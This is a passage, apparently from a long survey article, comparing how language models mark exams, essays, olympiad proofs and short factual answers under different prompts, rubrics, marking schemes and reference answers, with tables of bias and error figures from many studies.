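| Mistral Small 24B | +8.16 | −17.20 | 8.96 | 17.32 |

On the machine-learning exam, Qwen2.5-72B became about 12 marks stricter, which roughly cancelled its generosity of 10 marks. On the computer-vision exam, where it had almost no bias already, the same instruction tripled its error from 3.14 to 9.82. GPT-5.5 became 2.6 marks stricter on both exams. Its error nearly doubled on the computer-vision exam, where it was already too strict, but hardly changed on the machine-learning exam, where it went from slightly generous to slightly strict.

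Across 16 of the models, leaving out Llama 3.1 8B because it again gave everyone zero, the correlation between neutral bias and the change in error was −0.73. The more generous a model was at the start, the more the preamble tended to help. Some of this correlation is built into the calculation, because the change in error is the strict MAE minus the neutral MAE, and a very generous model has a large neutral MAE and so more room to improve. The biases in the table are more direct evidence that two errors cancelled. A generous start wasn't enough for Mistral Small, because the preamble moved its marks by 25 points when only 8 were needed.

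The adjective also mattered more on this exam than Habibullah and colleagues suggest. With both credit instructions in the prompt, Mistral Small's MAE was 17.32 when it was told to be a "HARSH" assistant and 8.63 when it was told to be a "FAIR" one. For GLM-4-32B, the figures were 12.18 and 6.74. The ban on partial credit was still the only single sentence that made models give most of the class zero.

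Here the lenient preamble pushed six of the 16 open-weight models tested out of range, not counting one that was already outside it, while the strict preamble pushed out four. Llama 3.1 8B marked 29.6 points below the humans with the strict preamble and 27.7 above them with the lenient one, so changing a few sentences at the top of the prompt moved its average across most of the scale. Among the closed models, only Google's cheap Flash-Lite left the range, with a lenient bias of +17.80.

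### Strict and liberal policies on a mathematics exam

At the University of Wisconsin–Green Bay, Sapkota and Murshed had the models mark their 28 discrete mathematics exams, each with seven questions, under two policies. The strict policy required explicit evidence and complete justification. The liberal policy allowed credit for valid mathematical ideas even if the notation or presentation was imperfect, but not for reasoning that wasn't there. Unlike the KAUST preambles, these policies specify what kind of work deserves credit.

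The table gives each model's results under the strict policy and then the liberal one.

| Model | MAE per question | MAE on exam totals | Correlation on exam totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.48 → 1.88 | 12.66 → 8.00 | 0.58 → 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.50 → 2.01 | 12.46 → 8.16 | 0.01 → 0.20 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2.22 → 1.89 | 14.70 → 11.79 | 0.38 → 0.41 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking | 2.29 → 1.87 | 15.96 → 11.25 | 0.46 → 0.45 |
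| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.52 → 2.02 | 16.29 → 11.14 | 0.48 → 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.49 → 2.11 | 18.39 → 13.75 | 0.46 → 0.44 |

Every model's error decreased on the totals as well as on individual questions. Sapkota and Murshed don't report average bias, but ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking's figures suggest that its errors under the strict policy were nearly all in the same direction. Its errors on the seven questions add up to about 16 marks, which is about the same as its average error on the totals. If it had marked some questions too high and others too low, the errors would have partly cancelled in the total.

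Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation with the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34, even as its marks moved closer to the humans'. Sapkota and Murshed conclude that getting the level of the marks right and ranking the students correctly are separate goals. But the fall is weak evidence that liberal instructions make the ranking worse. With 28 students, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.58 runs from about 0.26 to 0.78, and the correlations of four of the other five models changed by no more than 0.03. Gemini's average correlation on single questions rose from 0.43 to 0.45. Its correlation fell most on the last question, from 0.42 to 0.08, which was also the only question on which its error grew.

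The size of the improvement also needs careful interpretation, because Sapkota and Murshed added the liberal policy after the strict one had looked harsh in preliminary marking. They were correcting a fault they had already seen on this exam. Choosing the strict preamble for the machine-learning exam at KAUST after noticing that the models were generous would be a similar correction. On a new exam that the models over-marked, the liberal policy would probably increase the error.

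Even the improved totals were poor. The human totals ranged over about 30 marks, which for 28 students suggests a standard deviation of 7 or 8. On that estimate, giving every student the class average would have produced an average error of about 6 marks, compared with 8.00 for the best model. The models were also used through their ordinary chat services, and Gemini 3.5 Flash marked the exams acceptably only after the researchers split them into three batches.

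### Short and long rubrics

An instructor can also change severity without meaning to, by choosing how much of the rubric to include in the prompt. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested this with five open-weight models and three public collections of essays. The short prompt gave only the scale and, if there were several criteria, the names of the criteria. The long prompt added the full rubric, which describes the work that earns each mark.

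ASAP 2.0, the collection that Rangel and Davalos sampled, supplied 24,728 essays, each with one holistic mark from 1 to 6. The other two collections, DREsS and ELLIPSE, contain essays by learners of English, marked from 1 to 5 on each criterion of an analytic rubric. DREsS has 8,487 essays marked on three criteria, and ELLIPSE has 6,482 essays marked on six criteria. The table shows the average bias with the short prompt and then with the long one.

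| Model | ASAP 2.0 (holistic) | DREsS (analytic) | ELLIPSE (analytic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.66 → −0.44 | −0.64 → −0.85 | −1.04 → −1.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.39 → −0.05 | −0.19 → −0.34 | −0.66 → −0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.62 → −0.34 | −0.39 → −0.60 | −1.06 → −1.04 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −1.45 → −1.11 | −1.11 → −1.29 | −1.39 → −1.27 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −1.47 → −0.68 | −1.33 → −1.49 | −1.57 → −1.49 |

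All five models gave lower marks than the humans with both prompts. The long prompt made all five milder on ASAP 2.0 and stricter on DREsS. On ELLIPSE, it made two stricter and three slightly milder.

On ELLIPSE, bias on some single criteria changed more than the averages did. With the long prompt, Llama 3.1 70B's bias went from −0.12 to −0.55 on cohesion and from −0.74 to −1.07 on phraseology. Its grammar marks became slightly milder, with bias going from −1.04 to −0.95, but were still almost a full mark too low. With either prompt, the model was much harsher on grammar and conventions than on cohesion. Kucia and colleagues suggest that human raters forgive mistakes in grammar and conventions when the meaning is clear. The prompts also didn't tell the models that the writers were still learning English, which the raters presumably knew.

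Kucia and colleagues attribute the split between the collections to how the rubrics are written. They suggest that long descriptions of several criteria give a model too many demands to satisfy at once, so it falls back on strict marking, whereas a single long description helps it form one overall judgement. But only one of the collections has a holistic rubric, and that collection also differs from the others in its writers, scale and rubric text. The ASAP 2.0 rubric reserves the bottom mark for "severe flaws" and "pervasive errors", which may raise marks simply by showing how bad an essay has to be to deserve a 1. A proper test of the explanation would require marking the same essays with both kinds of rubric, each in a short and a long version.

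The short prompt may also have changed how the models used the scale. Llama 3.1 70B must have given some fractional marks on ASAP 2.0, even though the prompt specified whole marks. It matched the human mark on only 17.4% of essays. If it had given only whole marks, the other 82.6% would each have been at least one mark out and its MAE would have been at least 0.826, but it was 0.73. The long prompt seems to have largely prevented fractional marks.

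Other comparisons give little reason to expect a longer rubric to improve accuracy. *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring* (Yoshida, 2025) tested four small models, all now old, on English learners' essays. Three marked about as accurately with a simplified rubric as with the full one, and the fourth, Gemini 1.5 Flash, did worse as the rubric became more detailed. On the British psychology essays, Corsi and colleagues found that the full rubric increased Gemini 3 Flash's average error by 1.26 marks out of 100 and made practically no difference for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. At Cambridge, though, the most accurate of the 27 prompts for Gemini included the full rubric.

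Corsi and colleagues also tried to correct scale compression with a prompt that gave the models the usual distribution of grades and told them to counter the compression. The distribution alone had lowered GPT's marks by 0.90. All three models were already marking too low on average, and the added instruction lowered Claude's marks by a further 0.32 and GPT's by a further 0.22. It didn't make any of the models more accurate.

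### Wording as a control over severity

Instructors can use wording to control marking only if they know roughly how far a given phrase will move the marks. The KAUST results allow a rough test of this, because four closed models marked both exams with all three preambles. The table shows how far each preamble moved the average mark from its neutral level, as a percentage of the exam's scale.

| Model | Strict, computer vision | Strict, machine learning | Lenient, computer vision | Lenient, machine learning |
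|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −3.6% | −3.4% | +4.7% | +3.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | −7.4% | −4.0% | +7.9% | +7.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | −6.7% | −2.6% | +15.6% | +15.2% |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | −10.5% | −21.2% | +16.5% | +18.2% |

The lenient preamble shifted each model's marks by about the same share of the scale on both exams, but the size of the shift differed greatly between models, even between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The strict preamble's effect varied more between exams, and for Flash-Lite it was twice as large on one exam as on the other. Both exams came from one university and used the same prompt format, so the effects might vary more with other universities' exams or other prompt formats.

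Strict and lenient instructions may also differ in how much they change scores. In *Beyond Consensus* (2026), six models rated Korean essays and summaries of news articles. Telling them to be strict lowered their average scores by 0.754 points on the essays and 0.613 on the summaries. Telling them to be lenient changed the averages by only +0.086 and −0.057. At KAUST, the lenient preamble changed GPT-5.4's marks far more than the strict one did. An instructor therefore can't assume that the two instructions have equal and opposite effects, or that the same one is always stronger.

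Whether a shift in a model's marks improves agreement with human graders depends on how generous the model was to begin with. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) predicts that, for models that rate search results, a change of tone should improve agreement with humans when it moves the model's average score towards the human average, and reduce agreement when it moves the score away. Applying this rule requires human marks for a sample of the work. Without them, an instructor who writes "be strict" can't tell whether the model was too generous or already too harsh. Sunkavalli found that even a rewording with no intended change in strictness altered the models' order of severity in English, though hardly at all in Portuguese.

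The choice of model may matter more than the wording of the instructions. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 designs for judging whether answers were correct, and the model was the main source of variation. On items where the judges nearly agreed, the measured rate of leniency ranged from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The amount of reasoning had no effect on leniency in that study. At KAUST, however, letting Flash-Lite reason before marking moved its bias up from −1.78 to −0.15 on the computer-vision exam and down from +5.98 to −4.04 on the machine-learning exam.

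Anyone with enough human marks to choose a preamble safely also has enough to measure the model's bias and subtract it. Subtraction is better when all the totals need to shift by about the same amount. On the computer-vision exam, the strict preamble lowered Flash-Lite's totals by an average of 3.7 marks but barely changed their rank correlation with the human totals, which was 0.83 with the preamble and 0.84 without it. Subtracting 3.7 marks from every total would have had nearly the same effect, without the risk that another model would give the whole class zero with the same preamble.

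Instructions can tell a model which faults to forgive, which subtraction can't do. An instruction to accept imperfect notation, or to penalise a carried-forward error only once, gives the model a convention that the human markers already follow. It should raise the marks of only the students it applies to. The Green Bay policies come closest to testing this, but they also changed the general standard of evidence. A cleaner experiment would change one convention, then check whether only the answers it covers gain marks.

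## Tests on mathematical proofs marked by experts

Mathematical proofs test penalty size well, because graders can take off anything from one mark to all of them for a single gap. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and its American counterpart, the USAMO, each set six proof problems worth up to 7 marks apiece. A complete proof earns 7, a complete proof with a small flaw earns 6, and an attempt that makes no progress earns 0. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) sorts the marks into four bands: incorrect (0), partial progress (1 to 3), nearly complete (4 to 6) and fully correct (7).

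### What a gap costs

The second problem of the 2025 USAMO is to prove that a certain polynomial has a root that is not real. The marking scheme printed by Ma and colleagues gives 1 mark for reducing the problem to a simpler case and 2 marks for each of three further steps. A student who forgets to use the fact that two of the roots are different loses 1 mark. A student whose final lemma is flawed can get at most 5, and one who stops after the first of the three steps can get at most 3. Naming the right theorems without applying them earns no marks.

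These gaps can look alike. A student who writes "clearly, we may assume" might be skipping a routine check or assuming the very thing that needs proof. The grader has to work out whether the student could easily have filled the gap and how much of the later argument depends on it. Two graders can find the same gap and still differ by five marks because one treats it as an omission and the other thinks it invalidates everything after it.

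Deciding only whether a proof is correct is easier than awarding partial credit. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges labelled 5,062 proofs written by language models as correct or incorrect. Two judges who labelled the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with the judges 90.8% of the time. If the judges and GPT-5 all make mistakes independently, each is wrong about 5% of the time. A model this accurate can still misjudge how many marks an incorrect proof deserves.

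### Inflated marks in 2025

Models from early 2025 marked proofs much too generously. In *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), eleven models attempted the six problems of the 2025 USAMO four times each. Two people with olympiad experience marked every solution. Three models then marked the same solutions, with the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of marked work in the prompt. The averages below come from the totals for the eleven models.

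| Grader | Average total (of 42) | Bias per problem (marks of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 4.6 | |
| o4-mini | 9.4 | +0.8 |
| Claude 3.7 | 17.5 | +2.2 |
| o3-mini | 18.7 | +2.4 |

Petrov and colleagues report that the models inflated scores by a factor of up to 22. The highest factor comes from o3-mini, which gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 when the humans gave 0.9. Such ratios become very large when the human mark is close to zero, so the bias per problem is a better measure of inflation. Subtracting that bias would not have corrected o3-mini's marks, because it gave its highest total, 23.8, to a model that the humans had given 1.2.

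OpenAI's o4-mini came closest to the human graders. It gave the best set of solutions 12.0, compared with their 12.6, and was better than the other two models at penalising errors that invalidate a proof. But it gave 12.8 to solutions by o1-pro, another OpenAI model, which the human graders had marked at 1.2. After allowing for the human marks, Petrov and colleagues found that o4-mini favoured OpenAI's solutions by 41.3%.

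*RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, October 2025) looked more closely at which proofs models over-mark. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro marked model-written solutions to the 2025 IMO and USAMO problems, taken from the MathArena testing project, and 90 solutions to problems from past IMO shortlists. In the basic version, it marked each proof in a single pass, without a reference solution or marking scheme. The prompt gave only a phrase for each mark, such as "minor progress" for 2 and "one small flaw" for 5.

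Gemini separated complete proofs from incomplete ones well, but it gave credit to incomplete outlines and almost never gave less than 3 to a proof that made some progress. On the MathArena solutions, its marks correlated fairly well with the human marks (0.67), but its MAE was 2.32. Giving every proof the average human mark would have been more accurate, with an MAE of 1.87.

Adding a similar reference solution reduced the MAE on MathArena only to 2.27. The MAE fell further, to 1.49, when the model also broke the reference into steps and wrote its own seven-mark scheme before marking, and to 1.26 with the best way of designing the scheme. On the shortlist problems, the reference reduced the MAE from 1.76 to 1.58, and adding the scheme reduced it to 1.26. Averaging repeated runs of the single-pass grader gave no consistent improvement, so Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that the extra computation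 doesn't explain the gains.

### What the reference and the scheme each contribute

Ma and colleagues tested the two documents separately. Their collection, ProofBench, has 435 proofs by three models for 145 competition problems. Five experts marked the proofs using schemes that Gemini 2.5 Pro had drafted, and when two of them marked the same proof they were within one mark of each other 87.5% of the time. They could also consult a model's judgement of each proof, which may have pulled their marks towards the models'. This is the bias of six graders, in marks out of 7:

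| Model | Neither document | Reference only | Scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

Without a marking scheme or a reference solution, all six models marked too high. The scheme lowered their marks much more than the reference did, and it made o3 and GPT-5 slightly strict. Adding the reference to the scheme raised every model's marks again, by 0.3 to 0.8. The models may have become more forgiving because a reference solution shows how briefly a good proof can deal with the required steps, which a scheme only lists.

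Most of the over-marking was on bad proofs. Without either document, o3 over-marked proofs worth 0 to 2 by 1.7 marks on average. On proofs worth 5 to 7, it gave 0.8 marks less than it did with both documents. No grader can mark a worthless proof below 0, so some over-marking of bad proofs is inevitable. The 0.8-mark gap on the better proofs is harder to dismiss, because it is between o3's own marks for the same proofs and doesn't depend on errors in the experts' marks.

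Ma and colleagues think that a grader without the documents can't tell how much progress a proof has made, especially if it can't solve the problem. o3 over-marked other solutions by 1.4 marks on problems it had solved badly itself. On one problem from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, o3 with both documents identified that a key inequality fails for some values and gave the proof 1 mark. With neither document, it judged the same proof essentially correct and gave it 7.

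### Too harsh and too generous at once

The most accurate grader in the study, which Ma and colleagues call ProofGrader, takes the median of five o3 runs with both documents. Its MAE was 0.93 and its bias was almost zero, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. It was more than one mark too high on 10.8% of the proofs and more than one mark too low on 12.2%. Ma and colleagues read 50 of the proofs on which its marks differed most from the experts'.

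The harsh marks often went to valid proofs with mistakes near the start. In one, DeepSeek-R1 wrote down some wrong equations, started again and reached a valid solution. The experts marked only the final argument, but ProofGrader also counted the wrong equations against the proof. In another, o3 mislabelled a point in a geometric figure, and ProofGrader treated all the later claims about angles and lines as unproved. ProofGrader also sometimes penalised the same flaw twice, by withholding the marks for the affected steps and then deducting more for a major error.

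ProofGrader gave too many marks to proofs that had the sections and lemmas of the expected solution but a false central claim. It also treated fatal errors as missing explanations. One proof relied on the false claim that a quantity is never negative, and ProofGrader marked this as a step that needed more justification. When its marks were too high or too low, it had often identified the fault but given it the wrong weight.

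Ma and colleagues also tested a stricter prompt. The normal prompt let the grader give equivalent credit to valid alternative methods, while the strict one told it to follow the scheme literally and penalise any deviation. The strict prompt lowered the average mark by 0.30 for o3, 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.37 for o4-mini, a much more uniform effect than the harsh preambles had on the Saudi exams. This brought Gemini and o4-mini, which had been generous, closer to the experts' marks, but made o3 too strict. All three models also became worse at ranking proofs of the same problem, with Kendall's tau falling from 0.53 to 0.48 for Gemini and by slightly less for the others.

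### Errors planted on purpose

Nobody knows in advance how many errors a natural proof contains, so when a model marks one too generously, it is hard to tell whether it missed an error or deducted too few marks for it. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, dealt with this by inserting errors into correct solutions to the six 2025 USAMO problems. For each proof they chose a target mark at random, then inserted errors that should reduce the mark to that target under the marking scheme.

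The final set contained 48 proofs. The planted errors were mostly logical gaps (27), misapplied theorems (18) and conceptual errors (12), with a few calculation slips and incomplete justifications. Errors in the foundations of a proof carried heavier penalties because the later steps lost their marks too. Two experts marked the proofs independently. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one mark of each other 85% of the time. Their quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was 0.76, and the human floor was 0.62 marks.

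None of the 20 models tested reached a QWK of 0.70, even when given the reference solution and marking scheme. The highest QWK was 0.69, for the average of 16 runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The smallest MAE was 1.23, about twice the human floor. Neither majority votes nor the team's own method, which has a model argue for each possible mark, raised any model's QWK to 0.70. The models tested included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not the strongest models of late 2026.

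The models differed greatly in severity. With the same material and prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash marked 0.69 too low on average in a single run, while Gemini 3 Pro marked 1.35 too high, Qwen3.5-27B 1.73 too high and Kimi K2.5 2.24 too high. DeepSeek and Kimi were almost 3 marks apart on a 7-mark scale. With only 48 proofs, the 95% intervals are wide, roughly −1.3 to −0.1 for DeepSeek and +1.5 to +2.9 for Kimi, and they would be wider if they accounted for the small number of problems, only six. Elsewhere Ospanov and colleagues give DeepSeek's bias as −0.50 for a single run and −0.62 as an average over runs. It is well established that Kimi marks too high, but DeepSeek's tendency to mark too low is small and less certain.

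Gemini 3 Pro sometimes noticed an error in a proof but hardly penalised it. One proof that deserved 5 had an index in a sum that was off by one. Gemini gave it 7 in all 16 runs, and in one run it pointed out the mistake but called it a typing error. Another proof deserved 0 because it defined the central object wrongly. Gemini took marks off for the definition but gave full marks for two later steps that depended on it. Its average mark over 16 runs was 5.25.

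The second case may involve a mistake, but some of the disagreement may also come from a rule that the human graders knew but the model was not given, as with the Princeton proofs. Ospanov and colleagues decided that an error in the foundations should also lose marks in later steps. They mention that MathArena's 2026 scheme explicitly includes overarching deductions of this kind, which suggests that the 2025 scheme, the one the models received, did not. A grader who followed the 2025 scheme line by line could reasonably have given marks for the later steps.

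The test has other limitations. It uses only six problems, and their solutions are public, so they may be in some models' training data. Each faulty proof is a polished official solution with errors planted in it, whereas real contestants try approaches that lead nowhere, start again and run out of time. A grader with the reference solution could even find some of the errors by comparing the two texts. Because the 48 proofs contain 71 errors between them, the average biases still combine the effects of missed errors and small penalties.

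### When the marking scheme makes graders generous

Ospanov and colleagues also withheld the reference and the marking scheme, and most of the models became stricter, the opposite of what Ma and colleagues had found. The figures below are averages over repeated runs, so they differ slightly from the single-run figures above.

| Model | Bias with both documents | Bias with neither | QWK with both | QWK with neither |
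|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning | −0.62 | −1.41 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | +0.26 | −0.87 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | +0.96 | −0.60 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +1.37 | +1.57 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.90 | −0.15 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +1.94 | −1.00 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no reasoning | +2.06 | −2.51 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | +2.07 | −2.83 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
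| GPT-4o | +3.06 | +0.80 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Ospanov and colleagues tested 14 models or versions with and without the documents. Without them, all but Gemini 3 Pro gave lower marks, and 10 changed from generous to strict, although a few of those were only very slightly strict. Reasoning before marking mattered about as much as the choice of model. With both documents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the strictest grader in the study when it reasoned first and one of the more generous when it didn't.

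Both studies tested GPT-5. Withholding the documents raised its bias from +0.30 to +1.03 on ProofBench, Ma and colleagues' set of proofs, but lowered it from +0.96 to −0.60 on the proofs with planted errors. The two teams used different prompts, but Ospanov and colleagues found the same reversal when they ran two Qwen models on both sets. Withholding the documents raised Qwen3.5-9B's bias from +1.11 to +1.98 on ProofBench and lowered it from +3.23 to +0.63 on the planted errors. For Qwen3.5-27B, bias rose from +0.41 to +1.04 on ProofBench and fell from +1.54 to −3.40 on the planted errors. The reversal therefore probably comes from the proofs or from how the experts marked them.

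A likely reason is that a proof with a planted error still follows the official solution, so a grader who looks for matches will find one for every line of the marking scheme. Ospanov and colleagues describe smaller models doing this, for example by giving the mark for a theorem because the student had named it. Most of the ProofBench proofs, by contrast, are failed attempts by models. These may not follow the official solution at all, so a grader can easily see from the scheme how little they achieve.

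Kimi K2.5's marks for one geometry proof fit this account. The experts gave the proof 2. With neither document, Kimi found four structural errors and gave an average mark of 1.94 over 16 runs. With both, it gave 7 every time, awarding marks for a claim whose proof it had rejected when marking without the scheme. Kimi and Qwen3.5-27B agreed better with the experts when they were given less material, while GPT-5 and the reasoning versions of DeepSeek did better with the documents.

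A school that gives a model its marking scheme therefore can't assume the model will become stricter or more lenient. The effect depends partly on whether weak students tend to imitate the expected solution badly or try another approach.

### Newer graders

Some published results already depend on automatic grading. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), for example, compares proofs by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and other recent models using only scores from an automatic verification pipeline.

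The best test of newer graders is by Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three cheaper open-weight models marked 200 olympiad proofs from a public collection, IMO-GradingBench. They had a reference solution and general marking guidance, but not the scheme for each problem. Grayzel counted a mark of 6 or 7 as a pass and compared the models' decisions with the experts'. The published agreement statistics imply these counts:

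| Grader | Proofs passed | Passed, but experts failed | Failed, but experts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 57 | | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61 | 16 | 12 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 72 | 20 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77 | 26 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78 | 25 | 4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 88 | 36 | 5 |

All five models passed more proofs than the experts did, and 25 of Opus 4.7's 29 errors were passes for proofs it should have failed. This fits Ma and colleagues' finding that models with a reference but no marking scheme mark too high. The two expensive models agreed no better with the experts on which proofs to pass than DeepSeek or GPT-OSS did, although their marks followed the experts' ranking slightly better.

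DeepSeek-V4-Flash was again the strictest of the models, but on these proofs it was no stricter than the experts about what counts as a pass. Of the full collection of 1,000 proofs, it passed about 340 and the experts passed 341, while GPT-OSS passed about 423 and Gemma about 508. Grayzel describes DeepSeek as giving too little credit, but that description comes from an exploratory sample.

The prompt told the model graders to give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, whereas experts can also give marks in between, such as 4. The test therefore can't show how many marks Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro would take off for a gap in the middle of a proof.

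## Tests of how closely graders hold to the reference answer

The effect of a reference answer is easier to isolate with short factual questions than with proofs, where the grader also has a marking scheme to consider. For a short question, the grader usually gets only the question, a reference of a few words and the answer, and marks the answer right or wrong. A researcher can then change the reference and see whether the verdict changes. In most of these tests, other language models write the answers.

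A grader may reject a valid answer because the reference words it differently or omits it, or accept a wrong answer because it sounds right.

Programs that only compare text very often mark correct answers wrong because their wording differs from the reference. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) used such programs to mark 36 models on 15 tests. On tests of finding answers in a passage, Gemma 3 27B scored 28.7 percentage points lower with these programs than with a language model that compared meanings. Gemma nearly always used the required format, but its answers were too wordy to match the short references.

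Language models are much better at recognising a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference, but they still miss some. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had models check 2,000 answers to reasoning problems against references. GPT-4o judged 93% of the answers correctly overall, but only 87% of those with several values and 78% of those that were equations. Models often rejected a correct list because its values were in a different order, or a correct expression because it wasn't simplified.

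In *SLMJury* (2026), small models sometimes rejected correct mathematical solutions that used uncommon notation or non-standard derivations, much as o3-mini penalised unusual methods at Princeton. But in 60% to 65% of their errors, the three best judges accepted wrong answers.

### Separating the two mistakes

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, proposed a simple way to separate the two mistakes. They had 11 language models, all now old, mark nine other models' answers to 400 trivia questions against lists of acceptable answers. In their account, a judge applies the marking standard correctly with probability Pc. The rest of the time it ignores the answer and says "correct" with probability P+. This gives

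chance of passing a right answer = Pc + (1 − Pc) × P+

chance of passing a wrong answer = (1 − Pc) × P+

The difference between the two chances is Pc, so anyone with human verdicts on the same answers can estimate both Pc and P+. Mistral 7B had a Pc of 0.70 and a P+ of 0.87. It would guess on 30% of the answers and mark 87% of those correct, so it would pass 26% of the wrong answers (0.30 × 0.87).

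| Judge | Pc | P+ | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9% | 4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 12% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 26% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 34% | under 1% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 6% | 26% |

Mistral and JudgeLM had nearly the same chance-corrected agreement with the humans (0.66 and 0.65), but according to the table, Mistral was lenient and JudgeLM was strict.

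However, the figures for JudgeLM don't fit the scores that Thakur and colleagues report for it. About 70% of the answers were right, so a judge with these values should have passed about 54% of them (0.68 × 70% + 0.32 × 19%). JudgeLM passed about 75%, and it scored eight of the nine models higher than the humans did. For GPT-4 Turbo and both Llama models in the table, the same calculation comes within about one percentage point of the actual pass rate. A P+ of 0.81 would give 73% for JudgeLM, so the published 0.19 may be its chance of saying "incorrect" when guessing. If so, JudgeLM passed about 26% of the wrong answers and failed about 6% of the right ones, which would make it as lenient as Mistral.

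The judges' errors depended on what was wrong with the answer, although the account also assumes they are random. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were too vague, such as "December" when the reference was "December 20". For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 97% and 23%. A class that gives many vague answers would therefore get more undeserved marks than P+ predicts.

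In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), two thirds to four fifths of the judges' wrong rejections were on questions that the judge could answer correctly, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain most of them. At their default threshold, the same judges accepted 18% to 55% of the wrong answers.

### Graders with a false reference

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges rely on the reference by replacing true references with false ones. They took about 3,450 questions from four public collections and wrote two answers to each, one matching the true reference and one matching the false one. One question asked how many campuses the University of California has, with 10 as the true reference and 126 as the false one. Each of 13 judges marked both answers against both references. The judges had instructions to mark by the reference,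 so with the false one, "126" should pass and "10" should fail.

Some false references were answers of the same type, chosen at random from other questions. The others were plausible wrong answers written by GPT-5. The table shows results for eight of the judges on science questions with the randomly chosen references.

| Judge | Accuracy with true reference | Accuracy with false reference | Passed answers matching the false reference | Passed true answers |
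|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 95% | 99% | 8% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning | 99% | 85% | 94% | 25% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 98% | 58% | 93% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 57% | 32% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 50% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen3 30B, no reasoning | 99% | 49% | 15% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 36% | 30% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 93% | 35% | 47% | 77% |

*The last two columns are for marking with the false reference.*

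A judge that followed the reference would have 100% and 0% in the last two columns, and one that relied on its own knowledge would have 0% and 100%. GPT-5 came close to following the reference. GPT-4o marked almost every answer wrong, as if an answer had to both match the reference and be true, which no answer could do here. The small reasoning version of Qwen3 accepted most answers that either matched the reference or were true.

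Lee and colleagues conclude that the weakness persists in larger models. This is true within the Llama and Qwen families, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points of accuracy on any of the four collections with either kind of replacement. Since GPT-5 dates from 2025, the problem may be small in the strongest models of late 2026.

Further tests suggest that accuracy falls because the false reference conflicts with what the model already knows. Accuracy hardly fell when the false reference was the judge's own answer to the question. It fell more when the false reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. On a collection of general questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 37 points with random replacements, but only 13 with plausible ones.

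Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference reduced its loss on the science questions from 49 points to 34, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which step-by-step reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 the model had overruled the reference. In one, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the false reference was the actor Bing Russell. The model reasoned that the answer should be Shere Khan and marked a response that matched the reference as wrong.

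### Whether to overrule a reference

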